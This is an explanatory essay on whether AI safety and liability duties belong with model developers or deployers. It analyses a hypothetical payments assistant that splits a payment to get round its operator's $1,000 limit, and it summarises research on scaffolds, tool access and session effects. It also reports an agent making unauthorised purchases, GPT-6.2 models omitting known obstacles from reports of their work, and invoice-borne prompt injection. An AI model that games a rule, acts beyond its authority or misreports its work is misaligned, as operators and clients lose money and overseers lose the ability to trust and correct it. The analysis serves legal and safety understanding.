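# Should AI Safety Obligations Attach to Model Weights or to the Deployed System?

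## What are the model, the deployed system, and the duties that could attach to each?

Many AI products are the work of more than one company. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains an AI model, which is a mathematical function, too large to write by hand, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A deployer, such as a bank, shop or software firm, builds a product on that model and runs it. Some companies do both. When such a product does harm, courts and lawmakers have to decide which company should have prevented it and which should pay.

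In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeping company builds a payments assistant on another company's model. The assistant reads invoices sent to the bookkeeping company's clients and pays them from the clients' accounts. The bookkeeping company instructs it never to send more than $1,000 at once or to split a payment. A fraudster sends a client a $2,000 invoice for goods that nobody ordered. The assistant pays it in two transfers of $1,000, and the client loses the $2,000.

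Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without an instruction that warranted it. OpenAI had both trained the model and built the agent, so there was no second company to blame, as there is in the bookkeeping case.

### The layers of a deployed system

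The bottom layer is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. The weights start out more or less random, and a training algorithm, not an engineer, adjusts them. The algorithm gives the model the beginning of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and changes the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet. Nobody can simply look through the finished weights for a rule about splitting payments, so developers learn how a model behaves largely by testing it.

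Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights. Developers use it to turn a model that predicts words into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. In one method, people supply examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In another, called reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. Deployers can also fine-tune a model. The bookkeeping company, for example, might train its copy on several thousand old invoices.

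The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user input. The bookkeeping company's two payment rules are an example. A system prompt does not change the model's weights. The model processes it as text, together with the text of the invoice, and how reliably the model follows it depends on how well training has taught the model to rank one piece of text above another. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one such ranking, the "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. How far a prompt can steer a model has to be tested by experiment, but no prompt can physically block a transfer.

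The scaffold is software around the model that splits up tasks, calls the model repeatedly and passes its output to tools or other models. A tool is a function the model can call to act outside the conversation. In the bookkeeping case, the scaffold gives the model a new invoice, the model's output includes a transfer request, and the payment tool sends that request to the bank. Without the tool, the same mistake would have produced only incorrect text.

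System-level safeguards are protections outside the weights, such as an output filter, a permission check or a monitor. The bookkeeping company could have programmed the payment tool to reject any transfer over its $1,000 limit. Both payments would still have gone through, since each was for exactly $1,000. A check would catch the split only if it added up all payments to one payee or against one invoice.

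The border between model and system is less clear than this list suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gathers 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms from laws, standards and research, but only 43 of "AI model", and finds that many are ambiguous about where the model ends and the system begins. The paper proposes that the model is only the trained numbers and the architecture, which specifies how to compute outputs from those numbers. The system is then one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this definition, the system prompt and any database the model retrieves information from are outside the model. An adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that some fine-tuning methods attach to the original weights, is part of the model. Filters are harder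 to classify because some of them are trained networks themselves.

Developers often blur the line between model and system further by selling weights, filters and a system prompt together and calling the package a model. Sun and colleagues argue that a company whose product clearly contains a model should keep a model provider's duties, whatever else the product includes.

A Shanghai court has already considered the distinction. In September 2025 it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot built on another company's model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the ability to write sexual text was inherent in the model. The court looked at what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and how they configured the safety constraints, and concluded that they had shaped the chatbot to produce such text. They have appealed. Because the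 case depended on intention, it is a weak guide to accidents like the split payment, where nobody at either company wanted the result.

### Who controls each layer

Control depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the deployer's software sends inputs and receives outputs through an application programming interface (API). The developer can watch for suspicious use, verify its customers' identities, replace a faulty model and cut off a customer's access. Many developers let deployers fine-tune through the API, but the fine-tuned copy stays with the developer, who can withdraw it.

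Much still remains with the deployer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, commits the company to extra principles in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages companies that build on its API to follow them. A developer also sees only part of what its customers do. It may be able to log the assistant's request for a $1,000 transfer, but it has no list of the client's real suppliers.

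An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that whoever holds the weights can switch off any external filter that came with them and retrain the model until its built-in refusals disappear. The developer can neither monitor the copies nor recall them. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

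| Layer | Hosted access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, who can correct or withdraw them | Deployer; the developer cannot recall copies |
| Fine-tuning after release | Deployer, within limits the developer sets | Deployer, without technical limits |
| System prompt | Mostly deployer | Deployer |
| Scaffold and tools | Mostly deployer | Deployer |
| System-level safeguards | Developer around the model, deployer around the tools | Deployer, who can also remove any the developer supplied |

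The table covers control after release. Before release, the developer alone chooses the training data, trains the original weights and decides how much to test them, regardless of how it later releases the model. There are also intermediate arrangements such as structured release, in which a developer might give trusted researchers the weights and everyone else API access.

### What each company could have done

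We don't know why the assistant in the bookkeeping case split the payment. The fraudster may have written on the invoice that the sum was due in two instalments of $1,000, in which case the assistant followed the fraudster's text over the operator's. Or the model may have hit the limit and split the payment to finish the task. Some precautions work against only one of these failures, while others work whatever the cause.

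The bookkeeping company could have:

- put the limit into the payment tool's code, with a running total for each payee and invoice;
- required a person to approve any payment to a new payee;
- matched each invoice against the client's orders before the assistant saw it;
- delayed transfers for a day and alerted staff to repeated payments;
- tried the assistant on fake and oversized invoices before connecting it to real accounts;
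- chosen a more reliable model, or let the assistant prepare payments without sending them.

The model developer could have:

- trained the model to hold to an operator's instructions when a document contradicts them or a task cannot otherwise be finished;
- tested it on payment tasks, including tasks where splitting a sum gets round a limit;
- published the failure rates and warned customers not to rely on a prompt as a spending control;
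- made human approval of payments a condition of use;
- with hosted access, monitored for this kind of failure and corrected the model once reports came in.

If the bookkeeping company had downloaded the weights, the developer would have lost the last of these and had little means of enforcing the one before it. None of the developer's measures would have guaranteed that the assistant was safe. Hidden instructions in documents are a known form of attack. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that such attacks were succeeding less often, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. The *2026* edition therefore favours "defence-in-depth", which means using several layers of protection so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. It also warns that people have less chance to step in when an AI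 agent acts on its own, and a bank transfer is one example.

### Duties before harm and payment after it

A safety obligation is a duty to act before anyone suffers harm, such as by testing a model, installing a check, or reporting a danger. A regulator can enforce it even if no harm occurs. Liability is the duty to pay after harm has occurred. The two can fall on different companies. For example, a legislature could require the developer to test its model for payment errors and still leave the bookkeeping company liable to the client.

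The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but Ramakrishnan points out that it can also discourage the company from investigating its own product, because a record of known risks could help lawyers who later sue it. This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants regulation in advance as well as lawsuits afterwards.

In the United States, liability for accidents comes mostly from tort law, the body of largely judge-made rules on compensation for wrongful injury. Its most general rule is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the injury. Jurors in California must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under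 existing American law.

Strict products liability makes a commercial seller pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the seller was careful. It can apply to every company in the chain of distribution, from manufacturer to shop. It does not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, and probably does not cover one given away with no commercial motive. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot does, while courts have split over social media platforms.

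A product has a design defect when the plan itself is unreasonably dangerous, so that every copy shares the fault. Under one common test, jurors weigh the design's benefits against its risks, considering whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Another test is whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The idea fits some layers better than others. Leaving a running total out of a payment tool is plainly a design choice, but a tendency to split payments that emerged in training, and that no test caught, is harder to describe as anyone's design. In such cases, Ramakrishnan thinks jurors would do better to ask directly whether the developer had tested enough.

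A supplier may be separately liable for failing to warn adequately of a danger that it knew or should have known about, if a warning would have prevented the harm. Here the client would argue that the supplier did not say prompts are unreliable as spending limits. But tort law excuses some makers of sound parts that others build into a defective product, and some suppliers who reasonably rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass a warning on.

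When more than one defendant is responsible for the same indivisible loss, joint and several liability lets the plaintiff collect the whole sum from any of them. A defendant that pays can then seek a share from the others. If the bookkeeping company were bankrupt, the client could recover all $2,000 from a developer that was also at fault. Many American states have limited the rule, so a defendant may owe only its own share.

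Another obstacle for the client is that negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and the client has lost only money. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole" and wants courts to close it where an AI agent does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. Disobeying a rule about split payments is probably not serious enough. The client might do better to sue the bookkeeping company for breach of contract. If a similar failure in another product injured somebody, this obstacle would disappear, but it would still be unclear which of the two companies should be liable.

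### Three answers

Lawmakers and judges could attach the duties mainly to the model. The developer would have to train and test the model's weights to some standard before release, and would be responsible for how the model behaves in products that other companies build. In the bookkeeping case, judges would focus on the model's failure to follow a plain instruction.

The duties could attach mainly to the deployed system. The developer would then be in roughly the position of a parts supplier, and the bookkeeping company would be responsible for connecting the assistant to a client's account with no check on the total.

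Or they could divide the duties by control, so that each company answers for the layers it could inspect and change. The developer would be responsible for the original training and for what it told customers about the model's reliability. The bookkeeping company would be responsible for the tool, the permissions and the checks, and more responsibility would shift to it if it had downloaded the weights. Sun and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that a legal line between model and system is useful only where it matches a real division between companies that differ in their ability to foresee and reduce a risk, and that some identifiable party must bear each duty wherever the line falls.

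## How far can a deployer change a model's behaviour without changing its weights?

Dividing safety duties according to who controls each layer makes sense only if the layers a deployer controls significantly change how the model behaves. If a model behaved the same way in every product, its developer could test it once before release and every customer could rely on the result. The deployer would still need reliable checks around the model but would have little reason to test the model again.

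A model with the same weights can behave differently in different products. In several experiments from 2026, researchers changed only the scaffold, the tools, the instructions or the earlier conversation. Some of these changes had almost no effect on average, but the same change could make one model much safer and another much less safe. In a simulated bank, a model with a payment tool split a payment it had refused to make in conversation.

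### Six models in three scaffolds

The largest of these experiments is about scaffolds. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same test questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2, in the versions available in February 2026. The questions came from four safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers:

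- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages and tests for social bias. Some passages do not contain the answer, and the model should then choose "unknown" instead of guessing from a stereotype.
- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include common misconceptions.
- A sycophancy test has 500 multiple-choice opinion questions in which the user pushes towards one answer. A safe response resists the push.
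- A refusal test, which combines two benchmarks called XSTest and OR-Bench, has 500 requests. The model should help with the 375 harmless ones and refuse the 125 harmful ones.

In the direct setup, the model received each question in a single call. The ReAct scaffold let it alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The multi-agent scaffold had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise once. The map-reduce scaffold had the model break the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and combine the answers in a final call.

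This produced 62,808 responses. Gringras removed faulty records and analysed the remaining 60,112. Most of the faulty records were sycophancy answers that came from an older Gemini model by mistake, so Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy result.

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat an average difference of less than 2 percentage points as negligible. The share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold, so both differences were within the margin. With map-reduce, the share fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

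The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that act in the world. The only tools available were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question, and the models used them in only about a quarter of runs. In the other runs, ReAct amounted to a single model call with extra instructions.

Gringras also estimated that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in whether answers were safe, and the type of scaffold 0.5%. A scaffold could still make a particular model less safe. If it improves one model and worsens another by the same amount, the two effects cancel out and add nothing to the 0.5%. The benchmarks' larger share is unsurprising, since they differ in difficulty and in what counts as safe.

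### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce interfered with that format. In map-reduce, the model first reads the whole question and writes sub-questions. Workers, which are separate calls to the same model, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original question. A final call, the reducer, sees the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and must pick an option.

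Gringras recorded every call in 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models. Half of the original questions contained recognisable answer options, but the sub-questions almost never included them. The options reached the first worker in none of the 150 runs, the second in 3 of 148 and the third in 5 of 125.

Suppose a passage mentions two people who were near a stolen phone, and the options are the first person, the second person and "unknown". A worker that receives only the sub-question "Which details point to a culprit?" has no indication that "unknown" is an acceptable answer. It will probably list some details, which the reducer then has to turn into a choice. If the reducer names one of the two people, the answer counts as biased, even if the model would have chosen "unknown" when given the options. Part of the 7.3-point fall is therefore a measurement effect, because the scaffold changed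 the question as well as how the model worked on it.

To measure that part, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and ran five of the models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | With map-reduce | With map-reduce and options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
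| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options undid about nine-tenths of the loss for Opus, two-fifths for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. These shares are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. The new prompts also told the workers to take the options into account, which may explain some of the recovery.

Neither extra calls nor longer reasoning seems to explain the fall. When Gringras gave three workers the full question and had a fourth call combine their answers, the total score hardly changed. On a set of 200 questions, asking the models to reason at length in a single call changed their scores by between -0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by between 5.5 and 30 points.

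The format of a question can matter as much as the scaffold. In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers was 4.8 points higher in the open-ended form on BBQ, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score was 9.2 points lower. The ranking of the models also changed, with GPT-5.2 resisting the user's opinion most often in the multiple-choice form and Opus in the open-ended form. A program read the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones, so it isn't possible to tell how much of each gap comes from the scoring rather than the models.

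These results also show that the change in answer format does not fully explain the map-reduce loss. Open-ended answers scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA, yet map-reduce lowered the scores on both. The loss seems to have come from breaking up the question. Workers gave open-ended answers without seeing the options, and a reducer then forced those answers into the options. Gringras treats the exact mechanism as a hypothesis.

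Lost context is a hazard outside benchmarks too. In the recorded runs, keywords from the standing instructions reached every worker, but the answer options in the question mostly did not. If the bookkeeping company's scaffold gave each line of an invoice to a separate worker, every worker might receive the rule against splitting payments, but a worker given a $1,000 instalment would not have the invoice's $2,000 total. Retraining the model could not supply that total, so the company would have to fix its scaffold.

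### Large effects behind a small average

Models varied widely around the map-reduce average. Across the benchmarks, Opus lost 15.5 points, DeepSeek 15.1, GPT-5.2 6.9 and Mistral 6.1, while Llama and Gemini gained slightly.

The contrast is sharpest on sycophancy, where the same map-reduce scaffold, on the same questions, lowered Opus's share of safe answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama's by 18.8. The average change across the five models with sycophancy results was only +0.4 points. Llama may have had more room to improve, since in the experiment on question formats it resisted the user's opinion in only 15% of multiple-choice answers, against 42% for Opus. Whatever the cause, a developer that tested map-reduce on Llama would learn almost nothing about its effect on Opus.

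The multi-agent scaffold also looks harmless only when its results are averaged. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 87.6%, and on BBQ questions where the passage does not contain the answer from 96.8% to 98.6%. But on BBQ questions where the passage does contain the answer, it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. A company might well add a critic like this to make its product fairer and end up with one that refuses to name the right person when the evidence is plain.

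The exact figures warrant some caution. Opus 4.6 wrote much of the testing software and was also one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus out. Each scaffold had its own internal prompts, so the study cannot separate the effect of a scaffold's structure from that of its wording. The scaffolds were also basic versions of common designs, and real products add document retrieval, more tools and longer prompts. Above all, the benchmarks consist of questions, so they don't test whether a model takes wrong actions, such as making a wrong payment.

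### Giving the model a payment tool

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested a system very similar to the bookkeeping company's assistant. They simulated a bank ledger and told two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, that no single transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a larger sum to get round the limit was forbidden. The models then handled ordinary requests to move money, none of which asked them to break the rules.

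Each model worked in three setups. In the first, it could only reply in text. In the second, it had a transfer tool that recorded forbidden payments but let them through. In the third, the tool blocked these payments. Each model received 50 requests of each of five kinds in every setup, which made 1,500 scenarios across the two models.

One example is almost identical to the split payment. The model was asked to move $2,000 to another account as an "internal correction". Without tools, it refused and cited the limit. With the permissive tool, it said it would use two transactions and sent $1,000 twice. With the blocking tool, it tried to send the whole $2,000 at once and failed.

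The table shows how often each model broke the rules. In the text-only setup, a violation means advice that goes against the policy. With tools, it means attempting a forbidden transfer, even if the transfer fails.

| Kind of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | None reported | 0% |
| Ambiguity: calls the transfer an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | None reported | 76% |
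| Complexity: requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority: claims an administrator's permission | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Utility: describes an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In the text-only setup, Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of the complexity and utility scenarios, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that both models complied perfectly. In the emergency scenarios, Mistral broke the rules at the same rate with and without tools. Llama broke the rules much more often on baseline requests than in emergencies, so pressure from the user can't be the main cause of its failures.

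A larger problem is that the text-only figures measure a model's statements and the others measure its actions, since a model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer. The gap might mean that access to a tool makes a model more willing to break rules, or that these models are good at reciting a rule but bad at applying it during a task. Asking the text-only model to write out the exact payment request it would send could have separated the two explanations.

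Yu and colleagues also argue that blocked payments can hide how often a model tries to break the rules. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the setup that blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases in the setup that let them through. Because the figures come from different setups, they don't show that the safeguard stopped half of the attempts. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to execution constraints or enforcement, which is puzzling because the tool in the second setup was supposed to enforce nothing.

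The example of the $2,000 transfer raises a similar doubt. The researchers say that the model saw the same information in both tool setups and that they had turned off random variation in its output, so its first action should have been the same in both. But it sent $1,000 in one and tried to send $2,000 in the other. Something other than the blocking may therefore have differed between the setups.

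The study covered only one task and two older models, one of them very small by current standards, so its rates are weak evidence about the agents that companies build now. It does show that a text-only test can miss a serious failure. A bookkeeping company that tried Llama in a chat window would have seen it respect the limit every time, but when the model had a payment tool and the same rules, it broke them in most of the baseline scenarios.

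### What happened earlier in the session

A model's behaviour can also change during a session, even when its tools and instructions stay the same. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, built a benchmark of 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, including a bank account, an email inbox and a hospital's records. In each, the user asks the agent to use its tools for harm, such as committing fraud or invading someone's privacy. Before the harmful request, the agent completed between zero and 20 harmless tasks, such as checking a balance or reading an email. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether the agent had done the harmful thing or meant to.

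All seven models in the study were safer after 20 harmless tasks than at the start of a session. The paper reports that safety improved by "9–52%", meaning that the share of harmful requests a model handled safely rose by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B improved the most, from 5.7% to 57.8%, about ten times its starting level. The smallest gain was in the larger of two Gemma 4 models, which went from 82.9% to 91.8%, but this still cut its unsafe responses by about half.

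The improvement often came early. Llama-3.1-8B reached 38.8% after a single harmless task, but Qwen3-4B barely changed after one task and then climbed gradually from about 46% to 72.5%.

To find out what caused the change, the researchers replaced parts of the earlier conversation. Safety still rose when they kept the harmless requests but swapped the agent's replies for stock phrases such as "Sure, I can help", and for some models it rose further than with the real replies. When they instead kept the real replies and replaced the requests with random text, Llama-3.3-70B hardly improved, though Qwen3.5-9B improved by 20 points. On average, the requests mattered more than the replies. The researchers suggest that a run of ordinary tasks activates a more careful "agent persona", but none of these experiments tests that directly.

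Sun, Liu and Weng recommend that deployers have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it serves real users. This raised safety on two existing benchmarks, by an average of 23 points on one and 8 on the other, and left the agents about as good at using their tools. Pasting in stock replies instead, to save time, cut Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on one test of tool use from 78% to 50%, apparently because the model learned from the conversation that it could answer without calling any tools.

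The paper's claim that the weakness exists in all deployed agents goes further than its evidence. The tests covered open-weight models with at most 70 billion weights and excluded hosted models, partly because a hosted service's filters would have blocked many of the requests. The harmful requests also came from the user, whereas in the bookkeeping case the user is honest and the danger comes from an invoice. Nobody knows whether earlier tasks would help there.

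Still, the finding means that an ordinary engineering decision can affect safety. If the bookkeeping company starts a new session for every invoice, its assistant is always at the start of a session, when these seven models were least safe, which it would usually not be if the company kept one session open all day. The model's developer would probably not know which option the company had chosen. Most agent benchmarks present each threat at the start of a session, so they could make a model look less safe than it would be in a product with long sessions.

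### Changing only the instructions

The system prompt is the easiest layer for a deployer to change. After finding that the multi-agent scaffold reduced accuracy on BBQ, Gringras tested whether the wording of the review instructions could be the cause. The test kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions, from a neutral version to one that told models to search aggressively for bias. On 300 BBQ questions, the aggressive version lowered the accuracy of all six models, including Opus by 2.3 points and Mistral by 22. Mild instructions moved no model by more than 4 points. The aggressive wording made models more likely to answer that the passage did not settle the question, even when it did.

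Instructions can also partly correct a fault that came with the model. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's safety documentation, that both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their own work. A model might, for example, fail to mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the name "blocker deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

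OpenAI was both developer and deployer here, so it could find the fault in its model and compensate for it in its product. Because the fix is in Codex rather than the weights, another company building a coding agent on GPT-6.2 would have to know about the fault and write similar instructions itself. Developers therefore have good reason to tell customers about such faults and any instructions that reduce them.

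In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model. The update had been live for 16 hours and, the company said, had brought outdated instructions into use. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

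That explanation shows how much a few lines of text can change a model's behaviour, but it does not rule out the weights as a cause. xAI had a commercial interest in blaming code that it could easily delete. Even if the instructions triggered the posts, another model might have followed them by being blunt and informal without praising Hitler, so this model's tendency to take them that far could also have been a cause. A court dividing the blame between two companies would want to see the same instructions tried on other models.

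A safety instruction in the system prompt also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. When Sun, Liu and Weng added one, their agents became safer at every point in the session but were still less safe at the start than after 20 tasks.

### What a test of the bare model can establish

Even given these results, a developer's own tests have some value, because two of the three scaffolds hardly changed the average result and a model that does badly on its own is a poor choice for most products. But a good score for the bare model doesn't establish that any particular system built on it is safe. What a developer could achieve before release also depends on how well safety training carries over to new settings.

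In the pooled scores, Opus gave safe answers to direct questions 85.2% of the time and Llama 67.0%, a lead of about 18 points for Opus. With map-reduce, the lead shrank to less than 2 points. A company that paid more for Opus because of its score on direct questions, then put it into a map-reduce scaffold, would have lost most of that advantage, at least on these tests.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would tell one model from another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very good at this. Gringras concludes that nobody should use such a score alone to decide whether to release a model, and that each configuration needs its own test.

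The developer can do some of that testing by trying its model in the most common scaffolds, with simulated tools, at the start of a session and after many tasks, and publishing the results for each. It cannot try every customer's prompt, tools and software, and it may never see most of them. That does not settle whether the law should expect it to foresee a particular configuration. The deployer has the finished system and can test it directly. When the bookkeeping company tries its assistant on fake invoices, it should record the payments the assistant attempts as well as those that go through.

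The deployer's test results can also go out of date, because the developer can replace a hosted model. If a company tested its coding agent with GPT-6 Astra and then moved to GPT-6.2, the agent could become more likely to fail to report a missing file, even if the company changed none of its prompts, tools or software.

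## Which safety properties travel with the weights, and which exist only in the system?

A company that downloads a model gets whatever training put into the weights, which may include a tendency to refuse certain requests. It doesn't get the developer's monitoring staff or the software that screens each answer. A law about model weights can improve only what is in the weights, so lawmakers need to know how much of an AI product's safety comes from them.

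### Can a model be safe on its own?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by looking at a model alone, because safety depends largely on where and how people use the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker uses an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The attacker might write that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click on a link, but an honest colleague could send exactly the same text. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model never processes, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

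Other kinds of misuse work the same way. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about biology, which honest researchers also ask. A propagandist could have a model write accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. These requests don't show whether the user is honest, so a cautious model will refuse honest users and a permissive one will help dishonest users. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, where attackers use its output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses.

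The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies to many accidents, though less strongly, but they don't work it out. They accept exceptions where the output is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, then withdrew that exception when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nudity instead, a tradeoff Narayanan and Kapoor think is worthwhile. Their reasoning implies that a rule in the model can make sense even when the model lacks context, as long as little is lost by refusing everyone.

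In the bookkeeping case, the model could not have detected that nobody had ordered the goods unless the bookkeeping company had connected it to the client's purchase records, which better training could not have supplied. But better training might have prevented the split payment, because the model had the $2,000 invoice and the rule against splitting payments, which was all it needed to identify two transfers of $1,000 as a violation.

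Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions work best on the model and others on the system or its surroundings, and that deciding which takes careful judgement. O'Keefe objected to blanket statements that rule out either. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training and testing models is not useless, and the two sides differ mostly over where to look first. The split-payment case suggests a rough rule that a precaution belongs in the model if the model will usually have the information it needs, or if refusing everyone would do little harm.

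### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and medical equipment dealt with a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares their methods with those of AI developers. The developers' approach, "upstream" safety, examines what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, largely without regard to the products that will use it. The older engineering approach, "downstream" safety, examines a particular system where people will use it.

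The precautions a humanoid robot needs depend on where it works. In a care home, it might touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its contact force. In a factory, the people most at risk would probably be maintenance workers, and the main precaution might be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Downstream analysis starts from a hazard, "a situation which could give rise to harm", such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. Engineers then work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it, a method called fault tree analysis. For the payments assistant, one hazard is that money leaves a client's account for goods nobody ordered. This happened only because a false invoice reached the assistant, nothing compared it with the client's orders, the model requested the transfers, and nobody reviewed them before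 the bank acted. The model's error is only one branch of the tree, and an effective check on any other branch would have prevented the loss.

Engineers also work forwards from a faulty part to its effects. If a model sometimes ignores rules in its prompt, it can lose a client's money in a payments assistant, but the same fault in a program that writes limericks produces only a bad limerick.

Many safety engineers call safety an emergent property because it arises from how a system's parts interact. Inspecting each part separately therefore can't establish that the system is safe. Accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. If the fraudster had sent two unrelated invoices for $1,000 each, the model would have followed both of its rules and the payment tool would have stayed within its limit, but the client would still have lost $2,000.

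McDermid and colleagues apply the downstream view to Google DeepMind's safety framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as fully automated cyberattacks. They say these capabilities are not hazards in the engineering sense, and that from a downstream viewpoint nobody can assess a capability's benefit or risk outside an application. For example, a model that can acquire computing power by itself might use it to produce pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer.

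That seems too strict for a model that millions of people can use. If anyone can download a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer doesn't need to know which user will try. The context is the whole public, which the developer can assess about as well as anyone.

Engineers look for common cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once, and the risk of such failures is also a reason to work on the model itself. If thousands of products use the same weights, they all share any weakness in those weights. A shared weakness can also defeat a safeguard inside a single product. If the bookkeeping company had a second copy of the model review each payment, an invoice that misled the first copy might well mislead the second.

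### The safety element out of context

Suppliers sometimes analyse a part before they know which product will contain it. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the rest of the car, such as how hot the part will get or how quickly another component will cut the power after a fault, and shows that the part is safe if they hold. The carmaker has to check that they hold in its design. If one doesn't, somebody must change the car or the part, or show that the difference is harmless.

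McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult in practice to analyse a component's safety for every system it might go into. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Covering every layout was more complex than analysing one actual design. The motor had only a handful of possible layouts, whereas a language model can go into almost any software.

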